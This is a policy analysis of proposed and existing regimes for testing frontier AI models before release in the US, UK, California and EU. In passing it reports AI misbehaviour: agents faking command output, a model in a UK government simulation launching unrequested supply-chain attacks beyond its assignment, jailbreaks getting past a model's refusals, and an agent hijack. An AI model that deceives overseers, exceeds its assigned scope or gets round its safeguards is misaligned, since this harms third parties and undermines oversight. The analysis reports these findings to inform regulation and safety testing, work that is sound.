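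The case shows how much depends on when the review period starts. Kelsey could hold the drug back because she could reject an incomplete application. Under Gottheimer's bill, a developer might benefit from sending late or disorganized documents if the 30 days began as soon as the NSA got access to the model. The 2024 Senate bill gave officials some protection against this by counting its 90 days from the date they accepted the developer's notice.

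There are good reasons to let a developer release a model by default if the agency misses its deadline. Without that default, an understaffed agency could block a model indefinitely without explaining why, and a hostile administration could do so on purpose. Drug law still lets human trials begin after 30 days unless the FDA objects. That default is easier to defend because few people take part in an early trial and the FDA can halt it later, whereas an AI model can reach millions of users in a day.

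A default would be safer if the government could also act after release. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that presents "an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. If Congress passed both bills, the government could still stop a model that the NSA hadn't finished reviewing, but only by meeting that high standard.

Gottheimer has said the bill "isn't about stopping AI or stifling innovation", and the short deadline is consistent with that. The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Intelligence Committee.

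### The Sanders-Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a much stricter law in September. Their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. Companies would then have to submit plans to the department before developing a model and get its final approval before releasing the model to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). This is the closest of the federal proposals to drug law, since officials would have a say before the risky work began.

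Unlike drug law, the bill imposes a permanent ban. The FDA will consider any drug whose maker has good enough evidence, but under this bill no evidence would get a superintelligent system approved. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence to include any system that matches or exceeds human cognitive abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. Developers might disagree about whether they had already built such a system. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released its Astra model on the day Sanders announced the bill, and that the company's president said the model might count as artificial general intelligence.

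The ban also covers systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which would include the ability to deceive humans, according to Roll Call. If the department read this clause broadly, the ban could cover agents like those that faked command output in July, and so prohibit models that companies already sell.

Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". The sponsors justify the strictness partly by pointing to the companies' own promises. According to *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had each said that they would stop or pause if their models outgrew their safeguards, but none had taken meaningful steps to back this up. That was too harsh on OpenAI, which had paused some training in August,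 though on its own terms.

Casar told reporters that letting companies set rules by their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". He is right that drug makers and aircraft manufacturers can't certify their products on their own terms. But regulators in those industries can measure most of the harms they try to prevent, while the new department would need standards that nobody has written yet.

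Under Gottheimer's bill, a model is released without a finished review if the NSA is slow. By contrast, if the Department of Artificial Intelligence is slow to write its rules, the pause continues and advanced development stays illegal, including work that would have turned out to be harmless. Sponsors who think the next generation of models could be catastrophic will accept a longer pause, but others who want regulation won't. Brendan Steinhauser, head of the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the risk seriously but called for "a more measured approach".

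Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The article described the bill as unlikely to pass in Congress, which Republicans then controlled. Democrats will soon hold the majorities, but a bill that pauses American development would still need the signature of the president, who told the United Nations in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins.

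## Testing by government institutes before release

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) already test unreleased models, although neither can require developers to provide them. A legal access requirement would leave most of their work unchanged but end developers' right to refuse.

### The agreements

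Britain set up its institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. Leading companies agreed there that governments should help test their models before and after release. Nobody could enforce the agreement, and in April 2024 Politico reported that most of the companies had not given the institute early access. Cooperation has improved since then. Britain has signed memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, but these aren't legally binding and cover much besides testing.

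The US AI Safety Institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 and shifted its focus to standards and national security, but kept the testing. In May 2026 CAISI signed similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

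These arrangements could end quickly. A company can withdraw, and since Congress has never written CAISI into law, a commerce secretary could close it or give it other work. A House draft from June 2026 would establish CAISI by statute and have the secretary appoint its director, according to the *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office.

The institutes' access varies with the developer and the test. In September 2025 OpenAI said it had given UK AISI access to versions of its models without safeguards, unreleased prototypes of its filters against biological misuse, and the written reasoning of the model that monitors for such misuse. Neither institute has announced a minimum testing period. In their first joint report, in 2024, they wrote that they had limited time and finite resources.

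### What the published tests found

That report covered an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The two institutes tested its biology knowledge, its skill at hacking, software development and AI research, and the strength of its safeguards. They ran the same tasks on older models for comparison. On hacking challenges that UK AISI graded as apprentice level, the new model succeeded 36 percent of the time, compared with 29 percent for the best older model. Such comparisons can reveal a sudden jump in ability but not how much ability is too much. The institutes didn't try to say whether the model was safe.

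Anthropic had concluded in its own report that the model didn't need stricter protections. But the American testers found that most of the publicly known tricks they tried got past the model's refusals. Anthropic released the model to customers on 22 October 2024, four weeks before the institutes published their results on 19 November.

In April 2026 UK AISI published an evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had offered only to selected partners because of its hacking ability. Anthropic had reported that the model found thousands of serious flaws in widely used software, and UK AISI tested whether the model could also carry out a complete attack. The institute built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control, and estimated that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to take over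 the network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6.

The simulated network had no defenders, and Mythos Preview was not penalized for setting off alarms, so UK AISI said it couldn't tell whether the model could break into a well-defended system. The model also failed on a second simulation, of an industrial control system, but within about a month the institute reported that a newer version had completed that one too, which shows how quickly a government test result can go out of date.

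UK AISI tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, with OpenAI's filters against hacking switched off, and published a report on the model's conduct and skill on 28 September 2026. In a simulation, Astra completed a supply-chain attack (one that tampers with software its victims will install) that nobody had asked for, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026). The figure for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was 6.3 percent. OpenAI had already rated Astra's cyber abilities as critical, its highest level, but that rating concerns what a model can do when someone directs it. The test can't show how often Astra would make such attacks with its filters on, and OpenAI had begun releasing the model more than three weeks before the report came out.

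In 2025 OpenAI gave CAISI early access to ChatGPT Agent, a version of the chatbot that can operate a computer. CAISI's staff kept working on the system after release and found two security flaws, which they would have missed if a law had ended their access on release day. OpenAI's engineers at first thought that other protections made the flaws useless to attackers. CAISI then combined the flaws with a way of hijacking the agent, and the attack succeeded about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

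Most of the detailed evaluations CAISI has published since its change of name cover Chinese models that anyone could download, such as DeepSeek's. It has kept most of its findings on unreleased American models private. This probably makes companies more willing to cooperate, but the public usually learns of those findings only if the developer discloses them.

### Executive Order 14409

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House order that Trump signed on 2 June, gives the leading role in testing to agencies other than CAISI. The Treasury, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency CISA had to design the system, and they only had to consult the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent. The order doesn't name CAISI.

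Under the order's third section, several agencies develop a classified benchmark and set a threshold, which the NSA director applies to designate "covered frontier models". The director must consult the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA. Officials share the assessments with developers "as appropriate". Designation depends only on cyber abilities, so the order would not cover a model that gave expert help with a pathogen but was poor at hacking.

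Developers can't opt out of this step, as Breaking Defense (2026) points out. Christopher Koopman, who heads the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that the NSA would label models using a benchmark that developers "can't see or contest". He is right that the order provides no appeal, and a closing clause rules out any right enforceable in court by a company. But the order attaches no duty to the label. The NSA also can't test an unreleased model unless the developer lends it the model, so a company that refused to take part would mostly risk being labelled after release.

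The next clause sets up a voluntary framework. Developers may ask whether a model still under development counts as covered. They may then give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before its planned release to "other trusted partners". This release can come earlier than the public release, which many summaries give as the end of the review period. If a company lets partners use a model for two months before everyone else, the government could start work three months before public release. If a company skips the partner stage, the clause is unclear about which date applies.

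Developers may also work with the government to choose those trusted partners. The order is largely about defence, and this clause would let companies that run critical infrastructure look for weaknesses in their own systems before attackers get the same tool. Another section asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. The NSA's label is therefore partly a way to identify models that defenders should get first.

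The last clause disclaims mandatory licensing, so officials can't cite the section as authority to require a licence. The clause doesn't bind Congress or prevent an official from asking a company to delay a release.

The administration had considered going further. In early May Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, said the White House was studying an order under which models would have to be proven safe before release, like drugs. A draft completed later that month was voluntary but allowed up to 90 days of access. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the lobbying firm BGR. BGR also notes that the May draft left the commerce secretary out of the consultations.

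*Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (Lennett, 2026) reported that the White House had invited the heads of AI companies to a signing in late May, then abruptly postponed it. Semafor's *AI lobbying intensifies around unlikely deal* reported that Trump eventually signed in private and without notice, and that there was notable opposition inside the administration. *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026) describes the signed text as nearly identical to a draft that Politico had published on 22 May. The main changes were the shorter window and the place for Commerce.

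The agencies had until 1 August to finish the benchmark and the framework, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They completed the framework in August but have not published it. On 4 August Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Intelligence Committee, and four Democratic colleagues wrote to the administration about its "opaque standards" for judging models. Warner's office also called the government's responses to recent Anthropic and OpenAI models haphazard in *Warner, Colleagues Press Trump Administration On Chaotic, Opaque Oversight* (2026).

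There is a good case for keeping the benchmark secret, since developers could train their models to do badly on published questions. Hiding the procedure is harder to defend. Outsiders can't check what a company has to hand over, how long the NSA usually takes or whether it treats competitors alike, and publishing those terms wouldn't reveal anything about how to hack a network.

### Warner's bills and Cruz's objection

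In July, Warner introduced a U.S. Senate bill, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026*, to replace the invitation with a requirement. Developers would have to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that didn't would have a week to withdraw the model and hand it over before facing a possible fine of at least $100,000 for each day it was available. The bill would also let operators of critical infrastructure test new models against the kinds of systems they run, in a secure NSA facility. But a developer that had provided access on time could release the model without following the NSA's advice.

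Senators Brian Schatz and Andy Kim co-sponsored his second attempt, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act, according to PYMNTS's *AI Safety Regulations Gain Momentum in Congress Ahead of Midterms*. It would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department that could set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). They would also need safety plans and would have to report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

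The standards matter more than the longer window. If the government learned of a danger under the July bill, it could only advise. The September bill would let the board require security controls, although Roll Call mentions no power to refuse a release outright. The consequences of a bad test result would depend on the standards, which the board would write later.

On 29 September Warner asked the Senate to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can stop. Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the Commerce Committee, objected. He said he shared the concerns about safety and was writing his own bill on catastrophic risks with the Republican leader, John Thune, and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar.

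Cruz complained that the bill would give the board and the Commerce Department too much authority, and said he would prefer a role for "independent judges". Anthropic's draft bill also relies on a judge. A court would protect companies against an official who blocked a model out of spite or favouritism, but a judge would need evidence from tests of the model. Cruz's preference therefore concerns who should decide after the 45 days, and it could be added to Warner's bill without removing the access requirement.

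He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the "patchwork of state laws", and he described AI as a race with China. Preemption is probably the larger obstacle, because Republicans have sought it for two years and would lose leverage if they let a safety bill pass without it. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft under negotiation in the Senate would override state AI laws while allowing the federal government to block unsafe models.

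Cruz's complaint about haste was fair, because Warner's bill didn't have a number when he asked the Senate to pass it. Warner replied that he had "pared down" the text as far as possible and that waiting also had drawbacks. Earlier that month he had criticized the bill that Cruz and Klobuchar support for focusing on reports after an incident. "We can't wait to have an incident and then look back", he told Reuters, in an interview that The Straits Times published as *'I'm not a doomer'*.

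At least one Republican senator, Josh Hawley, agrees with Warner about testing. Hawley's own bill would put a testing programme in the Energy Department. On the day of Cruz's objection, he argued in the Washington Post that models should go through mandatory national security tests before release. Two days after the objection, Warner promised to keep pushing his bill but said he expected Congress to stay away until after the midterm elections (Belmore, 2026, *Warner vows to keep pushing AI safety bill after Republican objection*). Warner's bill has not passed.

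The Democrats' victory changes who writes the next version, because Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, could replace Cruz as its chair in January. Her 7 October plan calls for continuous testing by government and independent experts, and for audits to confirm that developers meet federal safeguards before they release a covered model, according to MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*. The plan would cover loss of human control and agents that escape from test environments, which Trump's order leaves out.

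### Britain's missing bill

Warner has suggested that British safety protocols could be a template for American ones. Britain's testing is still voluntary, although its government has promised to change that. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July, which sets out the government's legislative plans, repeated the idea in vaguer terms. In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said that a bill would turn the voluntary testing agreements into legal duties and make the institute independent of his department.

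Ministers then delayed the bill, partly to stay in line with the Trump administration, according to a February 2025 Guardian report. Kyle later talked about a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which would have taken longer. By early December 2026 the government had not published a frontier AI bill.

Britain has lost fairly little by delaying legislation, because UK AISI has obtained good access without it. The institute isn't a regulator, and engineers may speak more freely to testers who can't fine their employer, so a law could make them somewhat less candid. A law would help the institute most if a company stopped cooperating, since at present the institute would have to wait for the model's release to test it.

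A British duty would also have limited reach. Most models the institute tests come from American companies, and Britain could penalize them for releasing an untested model in Britain but not for releasing it elsewhere. A developer that disliked the terms could launch in the United States first and delay its British release.

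## Required audits by private evaluators

An audit requirement has private evaluators examine AI models, so a government can start such a system without first hiring a large technical staff. Most proposals schedule audits by the calendar rather than by release date, so a developer can release a model between audits.

### How an audit works

A public body decides who may do the audits. The FRONTIER Act would have the Commerce Department license the verifiers that audit the largest developers, and Anthropic's draft bill would have evaluators register with the same department. Registration mainly lets officials know who the evaluators are, whereas licensing also lets them withdraw a licence from an evaluator that does careless work.

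Developers normally hire and pay their own evaluators, so an evaluator that reports bad news may lose its next contract. Rif Saurous, who works at METR, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. A law can forbid fees that depend on the result, but the pressure Saurous described would remain. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a separate body that would accredit and fund evaluators, so that developers no longer pick their own.

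Audits also differ in what they examine. In a compliance audit, the evaluator reads test records, interviews staff and finds out who approved a release, to check whether the developer followed the law or its own safety framework. In a model evaluation, the evaluator tests what the model can do. Evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to know are still very hard to build, according to the Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026). A compliance audit gives a firmer answer, since an auditor can establish whether a test took place. But a developer can pass it with a dangerous model if its framework sets the danger thresholds too high.

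OpenAI's November agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire show how much an audit can cover. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the four evaluators may receive unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the work. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Apollo will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI chose the evaluators and agreed the terms, and Goodfire's work is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

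A yearly audit can come too late to warn anyone about a model. If an audit ends in January, the developer can release a model in February and replace it in October, so few customers will still be using it when the next auditor examines it. The prospect of an audit may still influence the release, because staff who know that an outsider will read their records have a reason to run the tests they promised.

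The law also has to say who receives the findings. The developer, a regulator and the public may each get a different version of the report. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, had one of the most detailed rules on this.

### From SB 1047 to Illinois

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost above $100 million. From January 2026, it would have required each developer to hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with the bill's safety duties. The auditor would have had access to unredacted material and been required to report any violations and assess the developer's internal controls. An auditor who intentionally or recklessly broke the rules could have been fined.

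The developer would have published a redacted version of the report and sent the same version to the state's attorney general. The permitted grounds for redaction included public safety, so the developer could have removed the most alarming findings from both copies. The attorney general could have requested the full text, but would first have had to notice the omission.

The bill also prohibited a developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The developer had to assess this risk itself before release, and the auditor would check the assessment at the next yearly audit. The prohibition also covered internal use beyond training and testing, though most later bills treat internal use more lightly. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction. If a violation caused harm or an imminent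 threat to public safety, the penalty could have reached 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and 30 percent for a repeat violation.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security if smaller, specialized models turned out to be as dangerous. He also asked a group of researchers to recommend safeguards. Their report supported independent third-party audits, according to Pasadena Now's *Newsom’s New AI Report Could Shape Legislation* (2025).

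SB 53, the bill that became California's current disclosure law, would originally have required independent audits from 2030. Its supporters dropped the requirement in 2025 to meet opponents' concerns, according to a California Assembly analysis. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies mainly on developers' own plans and reports.

Illinois has gone further than either state with SB 315, which will require annual independent audits of large developers from 2028. But companies will probably release several generations of models before the first audit is due.

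The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a think tank's comparison of the three states' laws, argues that disclosure is the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a reasonable objection to technical standards written into a statute but a weaker one to compliance audits, because an auditor can apply the developer's latest framework without legislators having to update the tests. The drawback is that the developer writes the standard it has to meet.

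### Approved auditors without compulsory audits

In September 2026 Newsom signed two laws that create a system of private evaluators but do not require developers to use it. AB 1405 sets up a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence and integrity. SB 813 lets the state designate auditors as independent verification organizations if they have demonstrated expertise in assessing the risks of AI models.

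CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows how the proposal shrank as it was amended. In an early version, the attorney general would have approved private organizations to certify AI models, and a developer sued over an injury could have defeated the claim by showing that its model was certified. A later version weakened this to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, which the victim could try to rebut. The final law makes an audit "relevant to, but not conclusive of" such a lawsuit.

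Those changes partly address the worry about false assurance, since a developer can't use a clean audit as a complete defence. They also removed a strong reason for developers to pay for an audit. The law expressly allows developers to release a model without one.

The Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating evaluators. Evaluators may charge market rates but may not accept a fee that depends on their conclusions. Each year they must report to the agency and the legislature on their methods and on any changes in their funding or governance. They don't have to report what they found in a particular model, so the state could learn very little about the AI.

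### California's November recommendations

On 18 November 2026, Newsom published recommendations that would require companies to use these evaluators. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the state would set baseline safety standards, and companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification through all stages of training, development and deployment. The Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations with advice from four outside experts Newsom had convened by executive order in September. In the same order, he told agencies to speed up work on SB 813 and AB 1405.

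The governor's summary applies the standards to "all AI companies". According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, which relays an Anadolu Agency report, the standards would cover major developers of advanced models. The narrower reading is more plausible, because few small companies could pay for continuous outside testing. Legislators would have to decide which companies are covered.

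Licensed evaluators would turn the state's standards into test procedures, examine the companies continuously and give the state their unredacted findings. CalMatters reports that the state could revoke the licence of an evaluator that lacked independence or expertise. The report also recommends that officials consider assigning evaluators to companies. This would more directly address the pressure Saurous described than a rule about fees would, because a developer couldn't replace a strict evaluator with a lenient one.

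Wiblin, a podcast host who wants California to adopt the plan, adds in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that companies would have to prove their compliance. If a company couldn't, a court could require that proof before allowing further development. Wiblin considers this reasonable because the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have called for evaluators inside every frontier company. Since no company can prove that a model is harmless, the burden of proof is fair only if the standards specify procedures and levels of protection.

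Continuous testing would largely close the gap between yearly audits, because an evaluator would already be at work as a release approached. But the governor's summary doesn't list a general duty to wait for the evaluator's approval. To stop a model quickly, the state would have to use a separate emergency power, which would let officials order a shutdown if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control. The order would take effect at once, and the developer could ask a court to suspend it. According to CalMatters, the power would apply when a company refused to contain the danger itself.

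None of this is law. The legislature returns on 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation once he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). An ordinary bill passed in 2027 wouldn't take effect until January 2028. Wiblin describes two faster routes. An urgency measure takes effect on signing but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs a simple majority and takes effect about three months after the session ends. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of each house, but Wiblin expects the two-thirds requirement to make the strongest rules harder to pass.

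### The federal proposals

The FRONTIER Act, a U.S. House of Representatives bill, would require yearly audits of whether large developers complied with their published safety frameworks. For the very largest developers, licensed verifiers would also judge whether the framework adequately reduces catastrophic risk, according to a summary of the bill. This would address the main weakness of a compliance audit, which is that a developer can pass by following an inadequate framework. The bill has three sponsors from each party. It went to two committees on 23 July and will lapse in early January unless Congress passes it first.

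The Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar would combine the power to block unsafe models with a "duty of care". According to a September Reuters report relayed by Stan, this duty would require developers to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. A company could challenge a block in federal court. By then, the negotiators had published no text and had not agreed how strong the blocking power should be or who would run the tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test models. If she prevails, the bill will be closer to an access requirement than to a system of private audits.

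Under Anthropic's October draft, registered evaluators would regularly review each covered developer and its models. An evaluator that found an "imminent enumerated risk" would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours, according to Baker Botts. The department could then ask a federal judge to halt the model, but the draft would bar all other federal agencies from suspending a model. This restriction could conflict with the NSA's role under the American AI Security Act.

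| Proposal | Trigger | Tester | Timing | Who can stop a model, and on what finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing cost | Private auditor hired by the developer | Yearly | A court, at the attorney general's request, for a violation such as releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk of critical harm |
| California recommendations | Major AI developers | State-licensed evaluator, possibly assigned by the state | Throughout training, development and deployment | State officials, on compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk of lost control; a court can review the order |
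| FRONTIER Act | More than 10^26 operations, with heavier duties for larger companies | Private auditor; also a licensed verifier for the largest developers | Yearly audit; verifier's report at least every six months | The commerce secretary, on an imminent catastrophic risk |
| Thune-Cruz-Klobuchar draft | Models with the most advanced capabilities | In dispute | Not announced | The federal government, on judging a model unsafe; the company can go to court |
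| Anthropic's draft | Very large models from developers with more than $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in AI research spending a year | Private evaluator registered with the Commerce Department | Regular reviews | A federal judge in Washington, at the Commerce Department's request, on a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people |

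### A dangerous finding a week before release

Suppose an evaluator is testing a new model from one of the largest developers. A week before the planned release, it finds that the model can guide a biology student through making a dangerous virus once someone has spent a day getting past the safeguards. The company believes a new filter will block such requests.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the developer would first have to consult its framework, which it must publish and follow. If the framework forbids release at that level of danger, releasing the model would break the law. The developer might argue that the filter brings the risk back down, and the July text would let it weigh the model's expected benefits against any remaining catastrophic risk. The verifier could disagree in its report but couldn't delay the release.

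The commerce secretary could block a model's release by issuing an emergency order, without going to a judge first. The secretary would need to find an imminent risk of catastrophe, which the bill defines as death or serious injury to more than 50 people or more than $1 billion in property damage, according to PolicyRisk. If the danger were that the model could help someone make a virus, the company's lawyers could argue that catastrophe was not imminent on release day, because making a virus takes time. The secretary would also have to know about the verifier's finding, and if the next scheduled report were months away, a quick response would depend on the verifier or the company contacting the department sooner.

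Anthropic's draft handles that last problem better. If the evaluator judged the risk imminent, it would have to report by Thursday at the latest. The Commerce Department would then have four days, including a weekend, to prepare a case and persuade a judge. Judges can issue temporary orders within days or even hours, but this one would have to weigh an evaluator's hurried tests against the developer's evidence about its filter. Nobody could show that the model had ever contributed to an attack. The evaluator would have shown that the model gives serious help, but the government would still need to persuade the judge that this help created a near-term risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries.

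If the judge wasn't persuaded by Monday, the company could release the model. The department could go back to court later, since the draft covers a model's use as well as its release. But that order would come too late if the company had already released the weights.

If an emergency order under the FRONTIER Act were mistaken, the company would therefore lose some sales while it contested the order, whereas a mistaken refusal by the judge under Anthropic's draft would expose the public to the model. The second outcome could be much worse, so the FRONTIER Act's sequence seems better for biological weapons risks, though a short deadline for court review would make it fairer to developers.

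In both versions, the evaluator happened to be examining the relevant model that week. According to their summaries, neither bill makes a developer wait for an outside evaluation of each new model.

### Preemption as the price

All three federal proposals would override at least some state AI laws. This preemption is the main thing developers and many Republicans would get in exchange for accepting federal oversight. The FRONTIER Act would override state laws that give AI developers new duties on risk transparency, auditing and incident reporting, but states would keep their authority over matters such as consumer protection and the safety of minors. Anthropic's draft would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting.

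Either bill could therefore cancel the Illinois audits before they begin, and much of the California plan before the legislature votes on it. Under the FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general could choose to receive developers' incident reports, according to Restrepo's *The FRONTIER Act Explained* (2026), but states couldn't add their own audit duties.

The argument for one national rule is serious. A developer trains one model for the whole country, so a strict audit law in California affects customers in Texas, whose voters had no say in it. If several states wrote different standards, evaluators, who are scarce, could lose time documenting the same tests in several formats. SB 813 already requires California's agency to accept audits prepared for substantially similar requirements where practicable, which suggests states could reduce the duplication themselves.

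The case against preemption depends on what replaces the state laws. Newsom has asked Congress to adopt California's framework or treat it as "a floor, not a ceiling", meaning states could go further. Under the California plan, officials could order an immediate shutdown and defend it in court afterwards. If Congress passed Anthropic's draft and it displaced that power, a shutdown in the same emergency would have to wait for the Commerce Department and a judge in Washington. Californians would then have less protection than their legislature was willing to give them. The weaker federal bill would still be an improvement for residents of states with no frontier AI law.

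The Commerce Department would need to write rules and license verifiers before the FRONTIER Act's verification system could work. If preemption took effect on the day of signing, states could lose the power to require audits before any federal verifier had started work. Congress could avoid this gap by letting state audit laws stand until the federal audits begin.

Wiblin reports that preemption is "basically off the table" for the rest of this Congress and expects the next one to struggle to find the votes. He thinks lawsuits are a bigger threat to California's plan. Companies could argue that compulsory reports violate free speech, that the state is regulating conduct beyond its borders, or that a shutdown before a hearing denies them due process. The court review in the November recommendations partly addresses the due process objection. Companies could also raise the other two against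 a yearly audit, so states have reason to draft even modest requirements carefully.

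## Testing rules already in force in the European Union and China

Developers that sell frontier models in the European Union must by law evaluate them, and companies in China must pass a government check before they open a chatbot to the public. The EU's rules cover dangerous capabilities but normally let the developer decide whether to release a model. Chinese officials can keep a service off the market, but their tests mostly concern its answers on politics and other sensitive subjects.

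### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

The EU's 2024 AI Act imposes extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly a risk of large-scale harm that comes with the most advanced abilities. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. Under Article 55, which has applied since August 2025, the developer must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including deliberate attempts to make it misbehave. It must also reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. These duties also cover open-weight models with systemic risk.

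Article 55 doesn't specify who must run the evaluations, and the Act's preamble mentions independent external testing only as one option. The rule on outside evaluators comes from the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which independent experts drafted to help companies comply with the Act. Signing the code is voluntary, but a company that hasn't signed must demonstrate "alternative adequate means" of compliance for the Commission to assess.

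### When a signatory needs an outside evaluator

The Code's Safety and Security chapter requires signatories always to assess four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; loss of human control; and the manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers. A signatory must finish a full assessment before it puts a model on the EU market, and the assessment must include testing by independent external evaluators as well as by the developer's own staff.

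The developer chooses the evaluator and must explain its choice. The evaluator must know the field, have experience testing models, keep information secure and agree to protect any trade secrets it sees. It must not depend financially on the developer, although the chapter doesn't specify how much paid work would make it dependent.

The chapter is more specific about access than the FRONTIER Act. Where appropriate, testers should get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, the model's written reasoning and its raw internal outputs. They also need enough time, for example at least 20 business days for most risks and methods. Some testers reportedly had only a few days at OpenAI in 2025. Because the 20 days are an example, a shorter test isn't automatically a breach.

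A developer can skip outside evaluators for a particular risk if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must either have gone on the market before the Code was published in July 2025 or have completed the Code's full assessment. The developer must also know the reference model in detail, which in practice usually means having built it. It must show that it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm, that the new model scores no higher on quick benchmark tests, and that no other known difference would materially raise the risk. A model that was much better at hacking but no better at biology would need outside testers for cyberattacks but perhaps not for biological weapons.

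This exemption makes sense for small, cheap versions of existing models. But developers decide for themselves whether it applies, and may disregard minor gains in ability. The chapter does not make clear whether a model that skipped outside evaluation can later serve as a reference. If it can, small gains could add up to a large one without any outside testing.

A developer can also go ahead if it looks for a qualified evaluator early and fails to find one, which is a real possibility while evaluators are scarce. The chapter's example of a sufficient search is a public call that stays open for 20 business days. If it finds none, the developer must allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risks are acceptable. By contrast, a drug company that couldn't find researchers to run its trials would have nothing to submit and couldn't bring the drug to market.

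### What the AI Office receives

Signatories send a report on each model to the AI Office, the Commission unit that enforces these rules. The report must contain the evaluation results, at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the developer's reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The developer must also describe the access it gave outside evaluators and include any reports they wrote, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. If it used no outside evaluator, it must explain which exemption applied and why.

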